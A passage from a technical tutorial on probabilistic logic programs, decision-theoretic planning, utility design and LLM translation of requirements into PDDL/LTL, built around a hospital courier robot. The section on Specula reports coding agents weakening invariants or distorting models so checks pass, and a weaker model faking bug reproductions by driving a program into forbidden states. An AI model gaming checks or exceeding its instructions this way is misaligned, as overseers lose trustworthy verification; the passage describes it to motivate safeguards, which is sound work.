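| A-NeSI (explain variant) | 90%, 0.02 s | 77%, 0.02 s | 66%, 0.03 s | 70%, 0.03 s |
| DPNL (exact) | 91%, 0.03 s | 87%, 0.48 s | 83%, 6.1 s | timeout |
| DPNL (stopped early) | 91%, 0.01 s | 86%, 0.03 s | 83%, 0.27 s | 72%, 1.9 s |

The approximate systems save time in different ways. Scallop, a Datalog-based system, can keep only the k most probable proofs of an answer. With k = 1, it would keep the courier's corridor proof and return 0.63 instead of the correct 0.792. Underestimating the probability that "the robot can deliver" is harmless, but the same shortcut would also underestimate the probability of a collision. A-NeSI trains another neural network to predict the result of the reasoning, so its speed hardly depends on N, but it gives no bound on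 its error. Its accuracies here come from short training, and its designers reported 93% for N = 4 with many more rounds.

DPNL works without a circuit, fixing one fact at a time and leaving a branch as soon as its outcome is certain. As it searches, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the answer. For the courier, a flat battery rules out delivery, which lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.9. A charged battery and a free corridor guarantee that the robot can deliver, which raises the lower bound from 0 to 0.63. If the search stops there, the answer lies between 0.63 and 0.9. Checking the lift as well gives the exact probability, 0.792. This is the most useful kind of approximation for a safety check with a deadline, because the bounds can settle the check before the search finishes. If the robot may go only when the probability is above 0.6, it can leave once the lower bound reaches 0.63.

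*XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026) describes a company's engine that compiles and evaluates circuits on a graphics processor. The engine gives the same exact answers as ProbLog2 but takes longer, so using a graphics processor does not automatically make exact reasoning faster. Its accuracy on addition is similar to Scallop's, at 95.6% against 94.7%. Keeping compiled circuits between training rounds made training 2.74 times faster. The engine also checks each finished circuit against its original formula to catch compiler errors.

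None of these systems can verify the network's probabilities. If `corridor_net` outputs 0.99 for images in which the corridor is free only 90% of the time, an exact solver will compute a precise but overconfident answer. Before relying on the result, the designer should collect images not used to train the network, group them by the network's output, and count how often the corridor was actually free in each group.

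## Adding utilities and finding the best strategy

Exact probabilities alone don't determine what the courier should do. Suppose engineers repair the service lift. The lift route now delivers the medicine with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot waiting at the pharmacy. The corridor route, with up to two attempts, delivers the medicine with probability 0.92 but strands the robot with probability 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0575.

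The goal "the medicine is on the ward" cannot rank these routes, because either may achieve it or fail. Tompits (2024) explains in *Einführung in Artificial Intelligence* that goals only divide states into good and bad, while utilities measure how good an outcome is. The corridor is more likely to reach the goal, but choosing it on that basis alone would treat a stranded robot as no worse than one still waiting for the lift.

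Expected utility takes that difference into account. To compute it, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If a delivery is worth 100, a stranded robot −200 and anything else 0, the lift is better:

```
corridor:  0.92 × 100 + 0.0575 × (−200) = 80.5
lift:      0.9 × 100                    = 90
```

### The umbrella program

Van den Broeck, Thon and colleagues (2010), in *DTProbLog*, extended ProbLog with decisions and utilities. KU Leuven's *Umbrella*, a page of the ProbLog project's tutorial, introduces the language with a small program about dressing for the weather:

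```
?::raincoat.    ?::umbrella.
0.5::wind.      0.3::rain.

dry :- not(rain).
dry :- raincoat, rain.
dry :- umbrella, rain, not(broken_umbrella).
broken_umbrella :- wind, rain, umbrella.

utility(dry, 60).        utility(broken_umbrella, -40).
utility(raincoat, -20).  utility(umbrella, -2).
```

The sign `?::` marks a decision, a fact that the solver may switch on or off. A strategy here is one setting of all the decisions, so two decisions give four strategies. Once the strategy σ is fixed, what remains is an ordinary ProbLog program, and its utility is

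```
Util(σ) = sum over worlds w of  P(w) × (total reward of everything true in w)
        = sum over rewarded statements u of  reward(u) × P(u, given σ)
```

The lower form is easier to use by hand because it needs only one probability for each rewarded statement:

| Strategy | P(dry) | P(broken umbrella) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0 | 42 |
| Umbrella | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 51 − 6 − 2 = 43 |
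| Raincoat | 1 | 0 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Both | 1 | 0.15 | 60 − 6 − 20 − 2 = 32 |

The best strategy is to take only the umbrella, but it leads by only one point, so slightly different numbers could make another strategy best. Taking both is the worst choice because the raincoat already keeps its owner dry and the wind can still break the umbrella.

### How DTProbLog finds the best strategy

DTProbLog's exact solver avoids running ProbLog separately for each strategy. It builds a binary decision diagram for each rewarded statement, with the decisions as extra variables that have no probabilities. It then turns this into an algebraic decision diagram, whose endpoints can hold any number instead of just 0 and 1. The conversion replaces each chance event with the weighted average of its two branches, so that only decisions are left. After multiplying by the rewards, the diagrams for `dry` and `broken_umbrella`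 are:

```
dry                          broken_umbrella
raincoat?                    umbrella?
├── yes: 60                  ├── yes: −6
└── no: umbrella?            └── no: 0
    ├── yes: 51
    └── no: 42
```

The solver adds these to the diagrams for the two costs, which gives a single diagram with endpoints 32, 40, 43 and 42. The best strategy is the path to the highest endpoint, 43.

Cho, Gouwar and Holtzen (2025), in *Scaling Optimization over Uncertainty via Compilation*, warn that taking a maximum and then a sum generally gives a different answer from taking the sum first. In the umbrella program, maximizing first means choosing the best clothes separately for each kind of weather, which gives 40 in rain with wind (raincoat), 58 in rain without wind (umbrella) and 60 otherwise (nothing). The average is 0.15 × 40 + 0.15 × 58 + 0.7 × 60 = 56.7, which only someone with a perfect forecast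 can achieve.

To get the order right, a solver can place all the decisions above all the chance events in its diagram, but this sometimes makes the diagram enormous. Cho and colleagues instead keep the order flexible and use the diagram to compute upper bounds for partly specified strategies. For example, once the search has found the umbrella strategy, which is worth 43, it can skip every strategy that includes the raincoat, because none can be worth more than 60 − 20 = 40.

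In *Algebraic Circuits for Decision Theoretic Inference and Learning*, Derkinderen and De Raedt avoid the ordering in a different way. They treat each decision as a number between 0 and 1, adjust these numbers step by step to increase the expected utility, and round them at the end. This allows a smaller circuit, but the search can stop at a strategy that is only locally best, so they restart it from random points. No method is fast in every case, because finding the best strategy is NP-hard even if every probability can be computed instantly.

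### Choosing whom to advertise to

Viral marketing is the usual test problem for these solvers. In the version from KU Leuven's *Viral Marketing*, Bernd, Ingo, Theo and Angelika form a chain, in that order, in which neighbors trust each other. Advertising to a person costs 2 and persuades them with probability 0.2. A person can also follow a trusted neighbor who has bought the product, with probability 0.3. Each sale earns 8.

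The best strategy DTProbLog finds is to advertise to Ingo and Theo, for an expected profit of 1.1584. A hand calculation confirms the profit. Ingo buys unless the advertisement fails and he doesn't follow Theo, so his probability of buying is 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.248, and Theo's is the same. Bernd and Angelika can buy only by following a neighbor, so each buys with probability 0.3 × 0.248 = 0.0744. The expected number of sales is 0.6448, and the expected profit is 0.6448 × 8 − 4 = 1.1584. If a sale earns 10 instead of 8, the best strategy is to advertise to everyone.

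Larger networks are difficult because every person adds a decision, so 20 people give about a million strategies. Wang and Lee (2019), in *Elaboration Tolerant Representation of Markov Decision Process*, compared solvers on random networks of 10 to 20 people. Their method searches through strategies and estimates the value of each from 50 random samples. It outperformed DTProbLog in both its exact and approximate modes. But 50 samples can be too few to rank strategies that are close in value. In the umbrella program, the typical error for "take nothing" would be about 4 points, four times the umbrella's lead.

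### Decisions in sequence

A DTProbLog strategy fixes every decision before the agent observes anything, which Derkinderen and De Raedt call the one-shot setting. A designer can partly get around this by writing a separate decision for each possible observation. With a reliable forecast of rain (but not of wind), "take the umbrella" becomes "take it if the forecast is rain" and "take it if the forecast is dry", and likewise for the raincoat. The best of the 16 strategies is to take the raincoat if the forecast is rain and nothing if it is dry, which has an expected utility of 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54. Writing separate decisions becomes impractical for long sequences of observations, since ten yes-or-no readings can produce 1,024 histories, each of which may need its own decisions.

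In an MDP, a strategy needs only one action per state, whatever happened earlier. The value V(s) of a state is the expected utility from there on, provided that the agent always acts in the best way. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

```
V(s) = max over actions a of
       [ R(s,a) + γ × (sum over next states s' of  P(s' | s,a) × V(s')) ]
```

R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) reduces the weight of later rewards. Value iteration starts with a guess for every V(s), then repeatedly substitutes the current guesses into the right-hand side of the equation to get better ones.

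Suppose the lift is out of service again, and the courier at the pharmacy can either cross or call a porter, who always delivers the medicine but brings it late. A late delivery is worth 75. An arrival on the ward, a stranding and a call to the porter each end the task, so no further rewards follow. With γ = 0.9 and all values starting at 0, the first step gives:

```
cross:   0.8 × 100 + 0.05 × (−200) + 0.9 × 0.15 × 0 = 70
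porter:  75
```

The pharmacy's value becomes 75, and calling the porter seems best. Repeating the step with this new value gives:

```
cross:   70 + 0.9 × 0.15 × 75 = 80.1
porter:  75
```

Now crossing is better, because a robot that fails to cross and stays at the pharmacy can still call the porter. Further steps bring the value to 80.9 but do not change the choice. The discount factor also needs care in safety work, because at γ = 0.9 an accident 20 steps ahead has only 12% of the weight of an accident now.

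### Languages for sequential decisions

PPDDL, the probabilistic version of the planning language PDDL, can describe this crossing almost directly:

```
(:action cross
  :precondition (and (at-pharmacy) (holding))
  :effect (probabilistic
    0.8  (and (at-ward) (not (at-pharmacy)) (increase (reward) 100))
    0.05 (and (stranded) (not (at-pharmacy)) (decrease (reward) 200))))
```

With the remaining probability of 0.15, nothing changes. RDDL, a later language, instead uses a formula for each fluent's next value, which is convenient when many things change at once. An MDP solver that accepts either format can then compute the strategy.

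Bueno, Mauá and colleagues point out in *Markov Decision Processes Specified by Probabilistic Logic Programming* that PPDDL and RDDL cannot straightforwardly express cyclic rules, such as when Ann may buy a product because Bob did, and Bob may buy it because Ann did. Their language, MDP-ProbLog, handles such cycles the way ProbLog does. The designer declares the state fluents and actions, and writes rules that link the current step (marked 0) to the next (marked 1).

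MDP-ProbLog reduces the sequential problem to many one-shot problems. For each possible next state, the solver adds a hidden statement whose utility is γ times that state's current value. Choosing the best action in a state is then a small DTProbLog problem, and solving it performs exactly one Bellman update. The solver compiles the program once and changes only the numbers between updates. However, each round of value iteration goes through every state, and 20 yes-or-no fluents give more than a million states. Bueno and colleagues checked the solver on computer networks arranged around a central machine. The best strategy for these networks is always to keep the central machine running, so they could confirm the results by hand.

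Wang and Lee's pBC+ extends the action language BC+ by adding probabilities and utilities to causal laws. Their program pbcplus2mdp translates a pBC+ description into an MDP and passes it to an existing solver. The main advantage of pBC+ is in describing indirect effects. In their example, a robot has to bring three blocks to another room. Each attempt to move a block costs 1 and succeeds with probability p. Any blocks stacked on top move with it, an indirect effect that pBC+ describes with a recursive law covering towers of any height. If stacking is free, the robot should build a tower first, which reduces the expected cost from 3/p to 1/p.

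DTGolog, the decision-theoretic variant of Golog, suits a designer who already knows most of the procedure. It splits an uncertain action such as `cross` into one ordinary action for each outcome, one of which occurs at random, so Reiter's successor state axioms still apply. Where the program leaves a choice open, the interpreter picks the option with the highest expected utility over a limited number of steps. Given the courier's choice `cross | call_porter`, it would choose `call_porter` if it looked one action ahead and `cross` if it looked two ahead. The interpreter searches only the strategies that the program allows, so it can miss one with a higher expected utility.

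For a courier with a few fluents, the simplest choice is PPDDL or RDDL with an existing solver. MDP-ProbLog and pBC+ are worth considering when the rules are cyclic or have many indirect effects. However, the pBC+ implementation, pbcplus2mdp, is a prototype, and the published tests of MDP-ProbLog are preliminary.

### Decisions when some outcomes have no odds

All these languages need a probability for every uncertain outcome. Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, drop that requirement by adding decisions and utilities to the credal semantics, which gives a range of probabilities when a world has several answer sets. This is their running example with hospital names:

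```
0.3::corridor_free.          0.4::dispatcher_in.
decision use_corridor.       decision use_dispatcher.
utility(delivered,2).        utility(misplaced,-12).

delivered :- use_corridor, corridor_free.
delivered; misplaced :- use_dispatcher, dispatcher_in.
```

A dispatcher who is in will either deliver the medicine or misplace it, and nobody knows how likely each is. For every world, the lower reward assumes the worst answer set and the upper reward assumes the best one. Weighting these by the probabilities of the worlds gives each strategy a range:

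| Strategy | Lower expected reward | Upper expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dispatcher only | −4.8 | 0.8 |
| Both | −2.76 | 1.16 |

The solver returns two strategies, "corridor only" for the best lower reward and "both" for the best upper reward. When they differ, the designer can calculate when the riskier one is worth choosing. Using both routes is better only if the dispatcher delivers the medicine more than six times out of seven when the corridor is not free. A hospital without evidence that the dispatcher is this reliable should use only the corridor.

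The algorithm has three layers. The innermost one finds the lowest and highest rewards among the answer sets of each world, the middle one multiplies them by the worlds' probabilities and adds them up, and the outer one picks the best strategies. A circuit normally has to process the decisions first, then the chance events, then everything else. The solver, aspmc3, relaxes this order for any statement whose truth already follows from earlier ones.

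Azzolini and colleagues compared aspmc3 with plain enumeration on a computer with 8 GB of memory. Enumeration could not handle more than 20 decisions and probabilistic facts combined. On one set of problems, aspmc3 solved a case with 18 decisions and 18 probabilistic facts in about 200 seconds, but ran out of memory at 19 of each. On a marketing problem, it handled 15 people in about 360 seconds and ran out of memory at 16. Decisions limited aspmc3 more than probabilistic facts did. It could handle 29 probabilistic facts with 2 decisions, but only 21 decisions with 2 probabilistic facts. The structure of the rules also matters, since aspmc3 solved a problem with 91 decisions and 91 probabilistic facts that relied mainly on three long rules.

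### How utilities go wrong

A solver finds the best strategy for the utilities it receives, so a mistake in them can produce a wrong answer without warning. It is easy to count the same outcome twice because DTProbLog adds up the rewards of everything that is true. Suppose the designer of the umbrella program adds `utility(wet,-60)` to emphasize that getting wet is bad, where `wet` means "not dry". The program already gives 60 points for staying dry, so the gap between wet and dry doubles to 120. The umbrella's value falls from 43 to 34, and the raincoat becomes the best choice at 40.

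In an MDP, double counting can also happen over time. If the reward of 100 is attached to the fluent "the medicine is on the ward" and the task never ends, the agent collects it again at every step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards add up to 1,000, which is far more than the penalty of 200 for a stranded robot. Giving the reward only when the medicine arrives avoids this.

Penalties can also be too small to deter. Suppose the designer subtracts 5 points each time the courier tries to enter a corridor in use. This lowers the value of crossing from 80.1 to 75.1, which still beats the porter's 75, so the courier drives in. A penalty of 6 would stop it for this medicine, but a medicine worth 200 on time and still 75 late would need a penalty above 85.

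The underlying mistake is to represent a ban as a finite penalty, which other utilities can outweigh. AGH's *Probabilistic Programming*, a lab exercise for students, gives `utility(death,-100)` and `utility(got_job,50)` as examples of ProbLog's notation. If those were a program's only utilities, the best strategy would be to take a 49% risk of death in exchange for a certain job.

Raising the penalty to a billion creates a different problem. If the estimated chance of a collision is one in a million on one route and two in a million on the other, the expected penalties differ by 1,000 points, ten times the value of a delivery. The choice of route then depends almost entirely on which estimate is lower, and few hospitals have enough data to tell such small probabilities apart.

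### Rankings and limits instead of prices

Lexical ordering ranks the criteria and uses a lower-ranked one only to break ties. Answer set programming supports it through weak constraints, which Azzolini and colleagues added to the credal semantics in their 2026 work. A weak constraint has a weight and a level:

```
:~ collision. [1@2]
:~ late.      [1@1]
```

The solver adds up the weights of the violated constraints at each level and compares answer sets at the highest level first. An answer set without a collision, however many late deliveries it contains, therefore ranks above any answer set with a collision. But the solver makes this comparison within a single world, where every probabilistic fact is already true or false, so the comparison doesn't rank strategies that each carry some risk of a collision.

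The same idea can be applied to risks, but the result is extreme. Lecture slides from UMBC (2010) list continuity among the axioms of utility theory. For the courier, continuity means that some gamble between an on-time dose and a stranded robot is exactly as good as a guaranteed late dose. With the utilities above, that gamble has a 91.7% chance of the on-time dose. Under a lexical ordering that puts stranding first, no such gamble exists, because even a one-in-a-billion risk of stranding is worse than a late dose. No finite utilities can reproduce this ordering, and a robot that follows it will never move if every trip carries some risk of stranding.

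One can instead maximize utility subject to an explicit limit on a probability. Latour (2016), in *Incremental algorithms for solving stochastic constraint optimisation problems with probabilistic logic programming*, gives the example of a criminal mastermind who chooses which links in a network to open to get a message to an accomplice. The mastermind maximizes the probability that the accomplice receives the message while keeping the probability that the wrong people hear it below a threshold. Latour observes that the solver needs an exact value only for the quantity it maximizes. A bound is usually enough for the constraint, which can save a lot of computation.

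The limit can also apply to an expected value. *Stochastic Constraint Optimization using Propagation on Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (2018) reverses the marketing problem by minimizing the number of people targeted while keeping the expected number of buyers above a minimum. In the chain from Bernd to Angelika, a minimum of 0.6 expected buyers requires two targets, because the best single target yields only 0.338.

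For the courier, the approaches lead to three different strategies:

| Strategy | Risk of stranding | Expected utility | Best under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the porter | 0 | 75 | Lexical ordering, stranding first |
| Cross once, then call the porter | 5% | 80.1 | A limit of 5.5% on stranding |
| Cross until the robot arrives or is stranded | 5.9% | 80.9 | Expected utility alone |

For risks that nobody can eliminate, a limit is usually the better remedy, because the hospital can discuss "at most 5.5%" more easily than a price for a lost robot. However, a limit complicates the solver's work. To cross once and then call the porter, the robot has to remember that it has already tried, and a rule that assigns one action to each of the MDP's three states can't describe this strategy. The designer has to add the number of attempts to the state.

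An outright ban is better placed on the agent's choices than on its outcomes. If the robot knows that the corridor is in use, the specification can remove `cross` from the available actions. If `in_use` is a chance event, writing `:- cross, in_use.` in a probabilistic answer set program deletes the worlds in which the robot breaks the rule but keeps the strategy that led to them. Azzolini and colleagues discard a strategy if the constraint leaves it with no worlds, but if only some worlds disappear, they ignore those and evaluate the rest. Suppose the corridor is in use with probability 0.3, and crossing has a utility of 70 when it is free and −500 when it is occupied. The true expected utility of crossing is 0.7 × 70 − 0.3 × 500 = −101. With the constraint in place, the calculation leaves out the worlds where the corridor is occupied and returns 49.

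## Turning plain-language requirements into formal specifications

Hospital staff write rules in English, and somebody has to translate them into logic before a solver can use them. A mistake in the translation carries over into every later plan, probability and proof. Whether the translator is a designer or a language model, this order of work makes mistakes easier to find:

1. Fix the vocabulary: list the objects, fluents and actions, and define each in a sentence.
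2. Write down what the actions do before writing any goals or bans.
3. Translate the requirements one at a time, using only the listed vocabulary.
4. Test the formulas on short runs that staff have already marked as acceptable or unacceptable.
5. Ask someone who knows the hospital to review the formulas, along with some runs that they allow and forbid.

With a fixed vocabulary, the translator can identify requirements that have no translation. For example, "Nobody should wait long for a medicine" cannot be translated if the courier's fluents don't include a clock. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested whether language models detect such cases. Employees of their company wrote 90 informal goals, half of which the given PDDL vocabulary could not express. Six models from 2025 handled 92 to 96% of the goals correctly.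 Their most common error was to write a formula for an inexpressible goal, which each model did for two to four of the 45. An earlier prompt without examples of inexpressible goals produced many more of these errors.

Effects come before goals because a goal can only use fluents that the actions change. If no action changes a fluent, a goal that mentions it is either true from the start or impossible to achieve.

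### One rule, two formulas

Take the rule "the robot must not enter the corridor while it is in use". The vocabulary already raises a question, because if the robot's own presence counts as use, the robot can never be in a corridor that is not in use. Suppose `in_use` means that a person is in the corridor. The rule still has two readings, written here in linear temporal logic (LTL), where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

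```
Entry:     G( (¬in_corridor ∧ X in_corridor) → ¬in_use )
Presence:  G ¬( in_corridor ∧ in_use )
```

The entry formula bans setting off into an occupied corridor. The presence formula bans being in one. Two short runs separate them:

| Run | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Entry | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A porter walks in after the robot | robot outside, corridor free | robot inside, corridor free | robot inside, porter inside | allowed | forbidden |
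| A porter leaves just as the robot enters | robot outside, porter inside | robot inside, corridor free | robot outside, corridor free | forbidden | allowed |

Neither formula implies the other. The robot can't guarantee the presence formula by itself because a porter may walk in at any moment, so the hospital would need a lock or a warning light. The entry formula lets the robot keep driving towards that porter. The hospital probably wants the entry formula plus a rule that the robot stops when somebody appears, but nobody has written that rule down.

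Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, describe systems such as NL2Spec, in which a language model translates requirements into temporal logic and asks the user about ambiguous ones instead of guessing. They report that these questions reduce errors, but that mistakes persist when a requirement is new or ambiguous.

### Why text that parses can still be wrong

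Suppose the requirement is "take the medicine to the ward" and a language model writes this PDDL goal:

```
(:goal (and (at-ward) (holding)))
```

The parser accepts it. A planner finds the plan "load, cross", and a plan validator confirms that the plan reaches the goal. After carrying out the plan, the robot is on the ward with the medicine still on its tray. All three programs work only from the formal text, so none of them can detect that this text doesn't match the English.

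In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models translate English descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, using a benchmark that pairs each description with a correct version. GPT-4o's PDDL parsed for 96.1% of the problems and a planner could solve it for 94.4%, but it had the intended meaning for only 24.8%. The best model they tested, a version of Gemma 2 27B that they had trained for the task, got the meaning right for 34.2%.

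Dantas and colleagues take their headline figure from this benchmark: 24.8 to 34.2% of translations into PDDL are correct. They conclude that specification is the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe, because a verifier that checks a wrong formula can report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan. The argument is sound, but the figure is out of date. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of automatic repair:

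| Model | Year of test | Correct, no example in the prompt | Correct, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 24.8% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 27B, trained for the task | 2024 | 34.2% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2026 | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 100% | 100% |

Repair explains little of the improvement, because Claude Opus 4.7 already got 96.7% right on its first attempt without an example. The old scores also count the use of the wrong PDDL dialect together with misunderstandings of the request. Zuo and colleagues found that models kept adding object types to problems whose vocabulary had none, a dialect error that a model can make even if it understood the request. When the researchers ignored this mistake, accuracy rose sharply.

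Planetarium is also easier than the designer's job. As *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out, it covers three classical domains and supplies the action theory, so the model only has to describe the starting state and the goal. Its descriptions come from templates, and *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2025) found that models do worse as descriptions sound more natural. Near-perfect scores on Planetarium therefore don't show that a model could write the courier's action theory from a nurse's email. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, GPT-4o had to simplify whole action theories and was better at combining actions than at working out the fluents to go with them.

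In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 turn English plans into state-transition models and LTL goals for the model checker NuSMV. The checker could not process 6.9% of the cases. On the rest, its verdict about whether the plan was valid was right 95.9% of the time, but some of the models that passed did not fully match the original plan, so even a correct verdict can come from a wrong model. Asking GPT-5 directly whether the plan was valid gave the right answer 99.6% of the time. The translation therefore lowered accuracy on this task, but it produced a model that a person can inspect.

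### From a description to a strategy

Saccon, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications*, had language models write the actions and rewards too. Their system works as follows:

1. An expert describes the scenario in English and supplies the probabilities, which the language model could not work out for itself.
2. The language model writes a Prolog program in three rounds: the initial state and fixed facts, then the actions, then the rewards. Each prompt includes worked examples and the output of the earlier rounds. In preliminary trials, this gave better results than writing everything at once.
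3. A person checks the program and corrects it.
4. A generator, also written in Prolog, applies every possible action to the initial state and to each new state it finds, until no new states appear. It then assigns probabilities and rewards to the transitions and writes the resulting MDP to a file.
5. Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, finds the best strategy. The query `Pmax=? [F "doneP"]` asks for the highest probability of eventually (F) reaching a state labelled `doneP`.

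GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini each wrote programs for 15 cases, five variants of each of three scenarios: a robot arm handing blocks to a person who builds towers, a vehicle crossing a factory among workers, and a robot with two grippers moving balls between rooms. GPT-4o wrote a correct program in 13 cases and GPT-5-mini in all 15. In both failures, GPT-4o wrote `ball3` instead of `ball3_position`. The 13 successes include a factory program with a stray condition, which the Prolog interpreter flagged immediately. In a trial with a real arm, four people, two of them from the research team, each built the towers successfully twice.

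These scores are not comparable with the 24.8% on Planetarium. Fifteen cases is a small sample, the prompts contained examples from two of the three scenarios, and one test case was among the examples.

Generating the MDP can be slow. For the largest tower case, which has 1,024 states, the published table lists times of 28.9 for finding the states, 780.8 for assigning the probabilities and 374.0 for writing the file, without giving a unit. Storm then took 11.7 or 18.7, depending on the objective. Generating this MDP took over 900 times as long as generating the 64-state version. The number of states can't be the only cause, because a gripper case with 2,027 states took less than 5 in the same unit. Saccon and colleagues cite the number of actions available in each state, which lengthens the step that assigns probabilities.

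Some of this system's built-in choices deserve review even when the Prolog is correct. If an outcome with probability 0.75 could apply to either of two towers, the generator gives each tower 0.375, although the person may well prefer one. Breaking a safety rule incurs a large fixed penalty in the rewards, so a strategy may still carry some risk of breaking it. The language model also writes two target labels from the same English description, one for maximizing the chance of success and one for optimizing the reward, and the user has to choose between them. In the factory, `doneP` means crossing without an emergency stop, while the other label means crossing as fast as possible, whether or not the vehicle has to stop. In simulations of the first three factory cases, the strategy for `doneP` always succeeded, while the other succeeded less than 4% of the time.

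### When an agent edits the property

Coding agents can also write formal models of existing software. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents read a program's code, documentation and bug reports, then write a model of it in TLA+, a specification language for concurrent and distributed systems. The agents also write invariants, properties that must hold in every reachable state. A model checker looks for violations, and the agents try to reproduce each one in the real program.

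Across 48 open-source systems, Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. Developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs the team reported. A typical system took under four hours and cost $57, whereas the team's earlier hand-written specifications took months. But the first drafts were unreliable, and the agents had to repair their models for all 48 systems and revise invariants for 36.

Cheng and colleagues warn that an agent told to make a check pass may weaken the invariant or distort the model. In one case, an agent's model of a system that kept copies of a log on several servers did not match a recorded run of the real program. The agent changed the model so that a server always overwrote the end of its log. The model then matched the run, but in the new model a delayed message could erase an entry that the servers had already committed.

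Specula caught this by combining two checks. The model must allow every recorded run, which stops the agent from making it too strict, and it must satisfy the invariants, which stops the agent from making it too loose. This works only if the agent can't loosen the invariants, so Specula requires evidence from the code, its history or its documentation for any change to them. Instructions alone are weaker protection. When the team replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the agent "reproduced" six false bugs by putting the running program into illegal states, which its instructions prohibited.

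Sometimes a weaker property is correct. The standard protocol for such logs requires committed entries to be in permanent storage, but the MongoDB database can, by design, commit entries that are still in memory. Specula found this in the project's history and used a weaker invariant.

The courier's designer would face the same question. Suppose the model checker finds the run in which a porter walks in after the robot, and the agent replaces the presence formula with the entry formula. The check now passes, but the change could be a correction or an evasion. The robot's code can't settle which, because the rule is about what the hospital wants and the code only determines what the robot does. Agents should therefore be free to repair the model, but any change to a property should need the hospital's approval.

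### Checks that catch a mistranslation

Test scenarios require the least work of any check. Staff mark a few runs as acceptable or unacceptable before anyone writes a formula, and a program reruns them after every change. This catches a mistake only if it changes the result of one of the chosen runs. For example, if the corridor never changes during a crossing in any scenario, the tests cannot distinguish the entry formula from the presence formula.

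In back-translation, a person or a model that has not seen the original requirement turns the formula back into English, and the author compares the two texts. But the English can reintroduce the ambiguity that the formula removed. For example, "The robot does not enter the corridor while it is in use" is a plausible back-translation of both formulas. Asking for one run that the formula allows and one that it forbids shows its meaning more clearly than back-translation does.

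Rosa and colleagues tried a related check, in which a language model compares the English directly with the PDDL. They inspected 24 of the model's judgments by hand and agreed with 13. The model had accepted 3 of the 7 wrong translations and rejected 8 of the 17 correct ones. The critic in their main experiments was GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger model may do better. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *ALPSBench*, models were much worse at finding faulty PDDL actions when the prompt was less specific about what to look for.

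Equivalence checking tests whether two formal texts mean the same thing. Zuo and colleagues' method turns each problem's initial state and goal into graphs of objects and facts. It adds any facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached, then checks whether pairing up the objects can make the graphs identical. The result is exact, but someone has to program the step that adds the implied facts for each domain. A more literal comparison, which allows only the objects' names to differ, works in any domain but can reject translations that have the right meaning. On problems with durations and numbers, at most a quarter of GPT-5.5's and Claude Opus 4.7's translations matched the reference under this stricter comparison, even though over 90% passed Rosa and colleagues' other checks.

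Equivalence checking also needs a correct version to compare against, which a hospital with a new requirement doesn't have. The hospital can instead compare several independent translations. For two LTL formulas, a solver searches for a run that satisfies one and violates the other. Given the entry and presence formulas, it could return the two runs in the table above. Agreement between translations is limited evidence that they are correct, because translators can make the same mistake. The models that Zuo and colleagues tested consistently added the same unwanted types, so a vote among them would have kept the error.

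This comparison is most useful for producing a short list of runs that the staff can judge without reading any logic. If they accept the porter walking in after the robot but reject the robot setting off into an occupied corridor, they want the entry formula. If they give the opposite answers, they want the presence formula. If they reject both runs, the specification needs both formulas. If they accept both, neither formula is right, and the designer has to ask what the rule was meant to prevent.

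## Proving properties before the agent runs

Once the hospital has approved its formulas, a verifier can try to prove them before the robot makes its first delivery. Many of these formulas use temporal operators, such as G ("at every step") in the presence formula. Another is F, which means "at some step, now or later". Here are four properties of the courier:

```
Safety:       G ¬(in_corridor ∧ in_use)
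Liveness:     G (requested → F on_ward)
Belief:       G (A cross → B free)
Probability:  P≥0.9 [ F on_ward ]
```

A safety property states that something bad never happens. A single finite run can refute it, such as one that ends with the robot and a porter in the corridor together. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, here that every requested medicine reaches the ward. Because a medicine may still arrive after any finite run, the verifier can refute this property only by finding an infinite run in which a requested medicine never arrives, such as one where the robot gets stranded permanently.

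In the belief property, `A cross` means that the agent's latest action was to cross, and `B free` means that the agent believes the corridor is free. This property can hold while the safety property fails, for example when a dirty sensor reports an occupied corridor as free.

The last property comes from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). It requires the runs that reach the ward to have a total probability of at least 0.9. `F≤2` adds a step limit, meaning "within two steps".

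### Why testing reaches so few runs

A test covers a single run. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) calculates how many possible runs a BDI program has. It models a program as a tree in which each goal has several plans, and each plan contains actions and subgoals. If a plan fails, the agent tries the goal's remaining plans, as in JACK and many other platforms.

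If a goal has two plans, one consisting of action a and the other of action b, it can succeed in four ways: a works, b works, a fails and then b works, or b fails and then a works. It can fail in two ways, since both actions have to fail and either can come first. More generally, if each of the two plans can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways, the goal can succeed in 2s + 2fs ways and fail in 2f² ways.

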